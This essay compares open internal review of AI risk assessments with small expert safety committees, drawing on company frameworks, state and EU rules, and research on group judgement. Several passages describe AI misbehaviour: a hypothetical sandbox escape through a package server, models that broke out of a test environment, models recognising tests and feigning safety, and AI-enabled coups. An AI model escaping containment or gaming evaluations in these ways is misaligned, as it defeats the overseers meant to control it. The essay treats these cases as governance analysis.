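# Open Internal Review of AI Projects Compared with Small Safety Committees

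## How AI companies review risk, and what open internal review would change

An AI company's risk assessment is a written judgement of what harm a model or project could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the safeguards are enough. Companies write assessments before they train, use or release their most capable models. A safety committee, which is a small standing group of experts and executives, usually reads the assessment and either approves the project or advises the executive who decides. Under open internal review, all or most employees can instead see the assessment, and any of them may question it before or after the decision.

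AI companies usually use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outsiders see little of this internal deployment, so catching mistakes in the risk assessment falls largely to the company's own staff. How many of them can do so depends on how the company organizes its review.

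### What goes into an assessment, and when

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It divides the assessment into two documents. The first, a Capabilities Report, gives the results of automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. For instance, a model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Because the tests only approximate these abilities, the report also includes any notes that should change how readers interpret the scores.

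The second document, a Safeguards Report, covers the defences that a model at High or above needs. It sets out each way the severe harm could come about and the safeguards meant to stop it, gives evidence that those safeguards work, estimates the remaining risk and notes the limits of what is known. It covers both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that does harm of its own accord. One argument that OpenAI lists against the risk from a misaligned model is that the model has no channel through which to do damage, for example because engineers have restricted its internet access and credentials. Whether that argument holds depends on details of the company's network that a specialist in AI risk may never have seen.

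When a model is assessed depends on its stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. For the research stage, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For internal deployment, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI agents that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. Similarly, Maheshwari and colleagues propose that every developer write a new report arguing that a model is safe to deploy whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. OpenAI tests every one of its frontier models before release. Other developers' policies also schedule tests before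 deployment, during training and afterwards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares such policies.

A risk assessment can meet the standards of its time and still miss something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long-running tasks. Failures appeared that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring it. This is modest evidence for involving more people in review, since the failures were found by using a model rather than by reading a document about it. It does show that the safety team's tests can miss problems that other employees run into.

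### OpenAI's two committees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a cross-functional group of company leaders. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a designee, appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final call when the group needs one. The group reads the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, may ask for deeper tests or an outside opinion, and recommends whether to deploy. Leadership then decides and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

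The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the company's leadership. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's change from a nonprofit-controlled company to a public benefit corporation, gives the fullest account of how the committee now works. Its members are part-time directors of the OpenAI nonprofit, chaired by Zico Kolter, and since the restructuring of October 2025 they have had the power to require safeguards and halt a release. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to this oversight. A few part-time directors without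 staff can stop a model when someone brings them a reason to, but they are badly placed to discover that reason themselves.

Other employees may request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They may also report suspected violations of the framework or concerns about how the company carries it out. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of noncompliance, but it does not promise to answer an employee who thinks that everyone followed the rules and reached the wrong conclusion.

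In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, called on OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would make the group's decisions binding. The change would have less effect than it seems if leadership kept appointing the group's members, because executives could still decline to reappoint them. It also wouldn't increase the number of people who read the material under review.

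OpenAI has since moved partway toward open internal review for training runs. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article about the September guidelines in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, 卜 writes that someone outside the group that wrote the safety documentation looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The documentation then goes to senior reviewers, including research heads or vice presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee also gets access, and the senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the documentation in performance reviews. OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published them.

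OpenAI's rules for release are also changing. The company was still using its Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met a Critical threshold for the first time. It had already begun preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team behind the framework in July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

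### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers have published less about who decides. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which its chief operating officer has co-chaired, and an AGI Safety Council under its co-founder Shane Legg for the most extreme risks. The early 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed these two and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of bodies that might approve the company's plan for a model nearing a danger threshold, so an employee could not tell from the list which council makes the final decision. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version with more risk areas and a refined assessment process, and the company updated that announcement in April 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could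 halt a deployment independently of executive leadership, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer.

Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the decision after receiving the test results and a recommendation. Employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish. Under Meta's framework of the same month, senior decision-makers likewise approve a model after specialists from several fields have assessed it. Neither framework gave employees in general the right to read the assessment. Meta has since published a fuller framework. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but judged that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to question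 a colleague's risk assessment will probably pay more attention to those actions than to the policy.

Anthropic differs from these companies in having a rule on sharing its risk reports with its staff.

### What the law requires

Maheshwari and colleagues read California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as requiring developers of frontier models to plan for the risks of internal use and produce reports on those risks. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

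SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, its internal governance and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and give the person who reports a monthly update, which is the closest thing in the three texts to a duty to answer. The channel is for "covered employees", whom the statute defines as people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's act has no equivalent channel. The EU Code is the strongest of the three on responsibility. Its signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risk across the levels of the organization, and promote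 a culture in which staff can challenge decisions.

OpenAI's response to these rules shows how much discretion they leave to companies. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework assigns responsibility to two legal entities, one for the United States and one in Ireland for the EU, and gives the Irish company's board oversight for EU purposes. It refers the reader back to the Preparedness Framework for how deployment decisions work. It covers internal use only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

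None of the three texts specifies which employees must be able to see an assessment, so a company can comply whether it sends its assessments to six people or to everyone.

### Five separate choices

"Open" and "closed" suggest a switch with two positions. In practice a company makes at least five choices, and it can make each of them differently:

| Choice | Closed committee | OpenAI's release decisions | Fully open process |
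|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read | Committee members | The Safety Advisory Group; other staff may request a summary | All employees |
| Who can comment | Committee members | The group and the experts it consults; any employee may report a violation | All employees |
| Who must answer | The project team, to the committee | The project team, to the group; the company investigates reported violations | The decision-maker, in writing, to every substantial objection |
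| Who decides | The committee | The chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse | The staff, by vote or consensus |
| When | Before the decision | Before it for the group; no set time for staff | Before the decision and again afterwards |

The right-hand column shows the far end of each scale, but a company can adopt open internal review without going that far on all of them. It could let everyone read and comment while one executive keeps the decision. It could let everyone read only after the fact, which would help the next assessment more than the present one. It could also open most of an assessment and withhold a part. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest something similar for external reports, with indicators of insider threat (the danger that an employee misuses or steals a model) going mainly to regulators in confidence. The same reasoning applies inside the company, where a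 full account of how an insider might steal the model would reach the employees who might do it.

The third choice is easy to overlook. A company can publish an assessment to its whole staff, collect two hundred comments and act on none of them. Two safeguards against this are a duty to answer, which requires whoever decides to respond in writing to substantial objections, and a named owner, who must handle a concern and is accountable for the outcome. OpenAI's dissent report comes with a duty to answer, but only for a single assigned critic. Open review would extend that duty to unassigned critics.

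### Finding and judging

A reviewer of a risk assessment has two different jobs: finding flaws and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One alert reader is enough to find a flaw.

A company wants to test a new model's hacking skills, with its usual refusals switched off, inside a sealed test system. According to the risk assessment, the system cannot reach the internet. The people who wrote the assessment tried to open outside connections, and every attempt failed. But an engineer who works on the company's build tools and has no safety role knows of a route. The test system may download software packages from an internal server that she maintains. If the server doesn't have a package, it fetches the package from the public internet. A model that can choose the package names it requests can use them to send messages out, and a model that is good at hacking might take over the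 server.

Suppose first that a closed committee of six reviews the assessment. The members ask for the record of failed connections, read it, and approve the test on condition that the team logs everything the model does. Nobody has been careless, but the committee has missed the route. The members could have found it by asking who runs the services that the test system depends on, and a good committee may have that question on its checklist. But the engineer cannot volunteer what she knows, because she is unaware of the claim.

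Now suppose the company posts the assessment for a week to all 3,000 employees, and 300 of them open it. The engineer sees her server in a diagram and completes the finding with a two-line comment.

Having more readers can help at this stage because each one adds a chance of noticing the flaw. If each reader has an independent chance *p* of noticing it, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 percent, six readers find the flaw about 6 percent of the time and 300 readers about 95 percent. But *p* may fall as *n* grows. Committee members read closely because it is their job, while someone who knows that 299 colleagues have the same document open may skim it and assume that the network team has checked, a tendency psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If this cuts each reader's chance to 0.1 percent, the 300 find the flaw only 26 percent of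 the time. That is still more often than six reviewers with a 1 percent chance each, but less often than six well-chosen reviewers with a 10 percent chance each, who would find it 47 percent of the time.

The arithmetic also holds only if someone in the company has the missing knowledge. Not For Private Gain recounts that the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in 2026 used a vulnerability nobody had known about. No number of readers could have pointed it out in advance.

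After the engineer posts her comment, the company still has to decide what to do. The head of security wants to rebuild the server's connection first, which will take ten days. The project lead proposes to start on time and have someone watch the server's traffic. A third employee thinks the company should not run such a test at all. They agree on the facts but disagree about how likely the model is to find the route, how fast a person watching the traffic could react, and how much a ten-day delay matters. Another hundred readers would add more opinions on these points, but it is much less clear that they would help the company reach a better answer.

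The closed committee could have settled the matter in an afternoon if it had known of the route. In the open process, the outcome depends on the other choices. If nobody is responsible for the concern, the thread may grow to ninety comments while the test starts on schedule. If a named executive must decide and answer the engineer in writing, the engineer learns either that the test will wait or why it won't, and she can object again if the answer is wrong about her server. If the company opens its assessments to staff only after the decision, the model may already have been running for a week when she comments.

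## The case for showing risk assessments to the whole organization

The case for open internal review starts with employees' specific knowledge, which a company can't gather in advance because it doesn't know which piece will matter. For example, the engineer who found the way out of the sealed test system knew how one server worked but was not an expert on AI risk. Supporters add that people write risk assessments more carefully when colleagues will read them, that executives can pressure or replace a small group more easily than a large one, and that employees can't check their leaders' decisions without knowing about them.

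### Knowledge spread across teams

The general argument comes from a debate about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He admitted that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to master scientific knowledge, although someone has to choose them well. But almost everyone knows something about their own circumstances that nobody else does. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers.

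A safety committee can recruit people who know how to measure a model's hacking skills, but not everyone who knows which passwords an AI agent inherits from the account it runs under or which monitoring logs lose entries when traffic is heavy. Sending the committee more data wouldn't help much. Hayek pointed out that the statistics a central authority receives lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be very significant for the decision. The record of failed connections that satisfied the committee in the example had this defect, since it covered only the routes its writers had thought of.

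Hayek's remedy was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices. An AI company can't let whoever maintains a package server decide whether to release a model. Open review adopts only part of the remedy. The company sends the assessment to the people with local knowledge, and each of them checks a few claims against what she already knows. Hayek's essay therefore supports having many people read the assessment, but it gives little help on who should decide about a risk that everyone shares.

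Redwood Research's May 2026 essay *How useful is the information you get* argues that employees at AI companies may hear early about some capabilities but that there is a lot they don't know. If so, an engineer is unlikely to learn by chance that another team's risk assessment depends on her server.

### Different ways of thinking

Readers may also differ in how they approach a problem. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, tested this idea by simulating problem solvers as simple search rules. Each rule starts somewhere on a circle of 2,000 points and looks for the point with the highest value. It tries three different step lengths between 1 and 20 in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps helps. A group of ten rules drawn at random from the 6,840 possible rules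 did better than a group of the ten that performed best alone.

In the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, Page explains that the best problem solvers may not be very effective as a group if they tend to think alike. When the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation, three of her ten best rules used the same step lengths (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. Rules that similar will often get stuck in the same places. By analogy, six specialists in AI risk might all overlook the same thing.

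Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, which supporters of diversity have cited widely. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It assumes that every solver sometimes stops short of the best answer, and that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress. It follows almost at once that all the solvers together will always reach the best answer, while many copies of the single best solver won't. In Thompson's example with six solvers, the theorem compares fifty random draws from the six with the best fifty of 10,000 draws, which will almost certainly all be copies of the same solver, and no employer faces that choice. She also built groups to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the median random group, so she concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness.

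*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) extends the objection by listing everything the theorem assumes. Two assumptions matter a great deal for risk assessments. The first is that all solvers value the possible answers in the same way. Employees who agree about a security hole in a server may still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the theorem can't support letting everyone judge that. The second is that no solver ever makes an answer worse, but a confident, mistaken comment can.

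Romaniega accepts that diversity matters, and one of his examples shows when. Four possible answers, a, b, c and d, run from worst to best. One solver can improve a to b and c to d, but gets stuck at b. Another can only improve b to c. Starting from a, neither can reach d alone, but together they can. A third solver, who can only improve a to b, adds nothing because the first can already do that. Similarly, an extra reader of a risk assessment is useful only if she can see something the others can't.

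Later work has not settled how often this happens. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many false peaks and many possible ways to search. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models don't reliably show when. Hayek's argument is a stronger basis for open review because it depends only on different employees knowing different things.

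### The arithmetic of finding

Supporters get their most impressive numbers from the formula for the chance that at least one of *n* readers notices a flaw, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each reader's chance of noticing it. If *p* is 5 percent, a committee of five finds the flaw 23 percent of the time and 200 employees find it more than 99.9 percent of the time. The programmer Eric Raymond expressed the same hope about software when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

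The result for 200 employees depends on three assumptions: that people read the assessment, that their blind spots differ, and that those who see a flaw speak up. Relaxing them changes the result a great deal:

| Who reads | Chance that someone reports the flaw |
|---|---|
| A committee of five, all of whom read and speak up | 23% |
| 200 employees, all of whom read and speak up | Over 99.9% |
| The same 200, but in 20 teams whose members all notice the same things | 64% |
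| Only 10 of the 200 (5 percent), all of whom speak up | 40% |
| Only 10 of the 200, each of whom reports a flaw she sees half the time | 22% |

In the last row, open review no longer has any advantage over the committee. Reporting half the time is plausible if each reader hopes that someone else will do it, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma.

The formula also assumes that the company will recognize a correct comment. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems with "low demonstrability", where it is hard to show that an answer is right. The engineer's comment is easy to demonstrate, because anyone can request a missing package and watch the server connect to the internet. A warning that a model behaved well only because it recognized the test is much harder to prove, so extra readers may help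 less with it.

An average chance of 5 percent also doesn't show what happens in the case that matters most to Hayek's argument, in which only one person knows. Suppose only one of 3,000 employees knows about the package server. A committee of five chosen without regard to this knowledge has a 1 in 600 chance of including her. If 300 random employees read the assessment, the chance that she is among them is 1 in 10, which is sixty times better but still poor. The company could raise it by alerting the owner of every system that an assessment mentions.

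### Writing for colleagues who know better

Open review could improve an assessment before anyone comments on it. Suppose the author of the sealed-test assessment is about to write that the system can't reach the internet. The record of failed connections would be enough to support this claim if only the committee were going to read it. But if the people who run the network will read it too, the author has a reason to ask them first, since a short conversation is easier than a public correction. If the claim is wrong, the author can then fix it before sharing the draft. This benefit is hard to measure, because an assessment that attracts few comments may be either careful or unread.

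The same pressure applies to promises. An author may write in an assessment that new monitoring will be ready before the test begins. The engineers who would build it know whether anyone has asked them to, so an author who expects them to read the assessment is less likely to make that promise without checking.

This deterrence depends on what authors expect, so it can work even when few people read any given assessment, but it won't last if authors learn that nobody reads the assessments. Authors could also avoid correction by making vaguer claims, so the argument is strongest when the company's rules require claims specific enough to check.

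### Pressure on a small group

Executives who want a project approved can weaken a safety committee without openly overruling it. They can appoint agreeable members, give the committee little time, or decline to reappoint someone who objects too often, as OpenAI's leadership could with its Safety Advisory Group. On a committee of six, replacing two or three members may change the outcome.

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies expressed this distrust in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that OpenAI had announced such a structure a week earlier, along with the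 news that it had begun training its next frontier model. This Safety and Security Committee included many of OpenAI's own board members. Two leaders of the company's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had recently left.

Showing risk assessments to the whole staff makes pressure on a safety committee more visible. A member who approves a weak assessment does so in front of colleagues who can recognize the weakness. If executives remove a member who objected, the staff can read the objection and judge the removal for themselves.

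But the company employs everyone who reads the assessments, and it may be able to discourage many of them from speaking up by firing a few. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that employees had until then been able to raise concerns and disagree openly. They called this freedom "an essential safety mechanism" and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

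*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes punishing the fired employees for being outspoken about safety. The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how they handled information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak, the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR, says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees who can't tell what could get them fired will probably comment less. The capture argument therefore depends on protecting commenters as well as having many of them.

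### Employees as a check on their leaders

The Right to Warn signatories had a further reason for wanting employees to speak. Without effective government oversight, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable to the public. They asked companies to adopt four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through an employee's financial interests;
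- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- "a culture of open criticism", in which employees may take concerns to those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter's principles would protect people who already know about a danger, but none would require a company to show its employees a risk assessment. Open review would increase the number of people who know.

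Some of what the signatories wanted has since happened, such as the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, though the Future of Life Institute still criticized Meta's non-disparagement agreement two years later. Public statements by staff have also drawn many more signatures. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. It's easier to sign a request to the government alongside one's managers than to tell them that their assessment is wrong, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about criticism inside the companies.

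*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) provides better evidence that employees can influence their leaders. After some researchers publicly attacked a political group that favours AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called off a further $25 million donation to it. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers, though OpenAI attributes its positions mainly to what it sees in its own technology. Curi says the researchers have influence because they are scarce, and companies compete for them with enormous pay. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly replied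 that Coxon was correct.

These employees were arguing about political donations, legislation and their company's general direction, all of which they could see. They couldn't have objected in the same way to a flawed assessment that only a committee had read.

Secrecy becomes more dangerous if the leaders themselves are the threat. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power illegally. People attempting a coup have traditionally needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. AI systems could do much of that work, especially if a few people had exclusive access to the most capable ones or had secretly made AI systems loyal to themselves. Such a plan would be harder to hide if people across the company knew what its models can do and who is using them. Daniel Kokotajlo,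 who signed the Right to Warn letter after leaving OpenAI, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secretly training AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task would increase both the risk of losing control of it and the risk of concentrating power.

The argument about coups also implies that the employee check may weaken as AI improves. Researchers have influence because their companies need them, and a company whose AI systems can do the research will need them less. Open review would help against a coup only if the company also had to assess how its own leaders use its models. Leaders planning a coup would have a strong reason to leave their own use out of the assessment, so staff would need to see usage records that the leaders can't edit.

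## The case for a small expert committee

If a company shows a risk assessment to all its employees, someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Defenders of small committees argue that few people have the expertise to do this well, and that the company must be able to hold someone accountable for the decision. They also want dangerous details to reach as few people as possible. They expect members to speak more freely in private, and point out that six people can meet within hours.

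### Rare expertise

Suppose tests show that a model gives a novice somewhat better help with a biological weapon than a search engine does. To judge whether the company should release the model, a reviewer needs to know which steps in making the weapon are hard, how closely the tests resemble real misuse, and how often similar safeguards have failed. An engineer who maintains a package server may know none of this. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes such assessments as extremely difficult for anyone. The risks change quickly, an acceptable level of risk is hard to define, and future models may only pretend to be safe during tests.

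Research on forecasting gives the argument some support. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared large crowds of ordinary forecasters with small crowds of elite ones and found that the small crowds did better in both prediction markets and polls. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, recommends averaging only the top judges' opinions when you can rank people by their past performance. AI companies can rarely rank their employees this way because most of the catastrophes they assess have never happened. A company could build a partial record by asking committee candidates to predict test results, but for now it has to rely on credentials and reputation.

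### The arithmetic of judging

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how a group's size affects the accuracy of its majority vote. Suppose each member independently picks the correct one of two answers with probability *p*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

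For an odd number of voters, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*. Take five experts who are each right 70 percent of the time. Exactly three of them are right 31 percent of the time, exactly four 36 percent and all five 17 percent, which adds up to about 84 percent. Other groups do better or worse:

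| Who votes | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 70% | 84% |
| The five experts and ten other employees | 70% and 55% | 79% |
| 201 employees | 55% | 92% |
| 201 employees | 45% | 8% |

The ten extra employees make the experts' decision worse even though each of them is better than a coin toss. Adding weaker judges lowers the average quality of the votes, but it also makes individual errors more likely to cancel out. With 201 voters, the second effect is large enough to make the group more accurate than the experts alone.

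The case against a staff vote therefore depends heavily on whether employees are right more or less than half the time. They could easily be right less than half the time on some questions. For example, a model that behaves perfectly in every test looks safe to most people, while a specialist may suspect that it recognized the tests. Employees who own shares in the company may also lean towards release, although experts own shares too. Nobody has measured how often employees are right when they assess AI risks.

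Condorcet's other assumption, that people make errors independently, is unrealistic for both groups. Everyone who votes has read the same assessment, so a misleading one will mislead many of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the theorem in which a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If the assessment supports the right decision 80 percent of the time, the majority of a huge staff will be right about 80 percent of the time. The experts' 84 percent is also too optimistic. If the five always agreed, they would be right only 70 percent of the time.

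Adding readers helps find flaws even when each reader is unreliable, because one reader missing a flaw doesn't stop another from seeing it. In a vote, however, each wrong answer cancels a right one. For example, 201 readers who each have an independent 45 percent chance of noticing a flaw will almost certainly find it, but a majority vote among 201 people who are each right 45 percent of the time will usually be wrong.

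This is a reason not to let all employees vote on a risk, but they could all still read about it, and their comments may improve the experts' vote. If the engineer's comment about her package server raises each expert's chance of being right from 70 to 80 percent, the committee's chance rises from 84 to 94 percent.

### Accountability

If hundreds of employees approve a model that goes on to cause harm, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) advises companies not to split ultimate responsibility for AI risk among several executives, since this can dilute it. The paper also repeats a common criticism of layered risk management, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

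The same diffusion of responsibility can affect a committee, and Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. The argument from accountability favors one named executive rather than a committee. A committee can still advise that executive, and it is small enough for its minutes to record who recommended what.

### Secrecy, privacy and speed

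An assessment of biological risk may describe the exact step at which a model helped, and a security assessment may describe how to steal the model. Each additional reader raises the chance of a leak, which follows the same formula as the chance of finding a flaw. If each reader has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the details, the chance of a leak is 0.06 percent with six readers and 26 percent with 3,000.

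Some readers of an openly shared assessment may be AI systems. The European Union's Code of Practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lists AI systems as possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and spies. If a company posts an assessment where its AI agents can search, a misaligned model might learn how the company tests and monitors it.

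These are good reasons to withhold part of an assessment, but most of the document may be harmless. The engineer who found the route out of the sealed test system needed to see a network diagram but no biology. But the diagram could also help someone planning a theft, so a company can't always remove what would help an attacker and still give reviewers what they need.

Defenders of committees also value privacy for the members' sake. In a closed meeting, a member can admit that she doesn't understand a test, or change her mind, without 3,000 colleagues watching. It would take experiments to find out whether people are more candid in private.

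Speed matters most after something has gone wrong. Under the Code, a developer must send regulators an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The report must include any response the company has made or plans to make. A week of staff comments would miss both deadlines. But a company usually knows weeks ahead that it will release a model, so speed is a weaker reason for keeping the release assessment from staff.

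A committee's rules can also make it slow. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, requires eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and normally two days for remote ones, according to Schuett and colleagues. An ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, had only two official meetings a year. To decide within hours, a committee needs members who are available at short notice and a rule that lets them meet without waiting for management to call a meeting.

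### How to design the committee

Schuett and colleagues use "ethics board" for any group meant to promote ethical behaviour at a company, which includes safety committees. They divide its design into five questions:

| Question | Main options | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What should it do? | Advise directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, review risk management, interpret ethics principles, hear whistleblowers | It should add a layer of defence to other checks |
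| What is its legal structure? | Part of the company, or a separate body under contract | An external board is more independent; an internal one gets information more easily |
| Who sits on it? | Usually 10 to 20 people, working part-time or full-time | Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and busier boards need more members |
| How does it decide? | By vote, with advisory or binding results | Binding decisions are probably more effective, but many companies would resist them |
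| What resources does it have? | Money, information and outside experts | Money directly from the company gives the company leverage |

The paper concedes that internal boards have several weaknesses. Senior managers or directors can disband them whenever they like. It is very difficult, if not impossible, to make their decisions legally binding, so they depend on good relationships with the people they are meant to restrain. Their members have less protection if they recommend something unpopular, and find it much harder to talk openly about risks when the remedy would cost the company money. This weakens the argument from privacy, since meeting in private doesn't protect a member from a manager who learns what she said. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is internal and advisory, is exposed to all of these problems.

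An external board avoids some of them. Meta funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, and the board can overrule Meta on individual pieces of content. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, it was the only ethics board whose decisions were binding. Even under a binding contract, a company that ignores the board faces at worst a legal claim for breach of contract. External members also take longer to learn how the company works, so they are even less likely than an internal committee to have heard of the package server.

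*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that, for internal deployment, a team of the company's own technical and governance staff write a report on each case and an independent board, possibly made up of outside experts, make the final decision. This would separate the decision from the people who want to use the model, but the board would still depend on the team's findings.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

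A committee that reads only what a project team sends it can't easily tell what the team has left out. Schuett's answer is internal audit, a permanent group of employees who check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board of directors instead of to executives. The idea comes from an arrangement common in banking and other industries called the three lines of defence:

- The first line consists of the people who build and run the product. They own its risks, with responsibility rising from the head of a research project to an executive such as the chief scientist.
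- The second line consists of risk, legal and compliance specialists, who help the builders and challenge their work.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both.

In the sealed-test example, the project team would write the assessment and risk specialists would question it. Internal auditors wouldn't usually repeat the test, but they might check whether, in ten past assessments, anyone had asked the owners of connected systems to confirm the claims about those systems. If nobody had, the auditors would tell the directors to trust such claims less. The auditors could have exposed the committee's blind spot this way without knowing anything about the server.

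In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) expects two other benefits from internal auditors. They would give directors, who often work part-time and depend on executives for information, an independent source. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to need such a source because it has no known staff of its own. Auditors could also receive whistleblowers' concerns without sending sensitive information outside the company.

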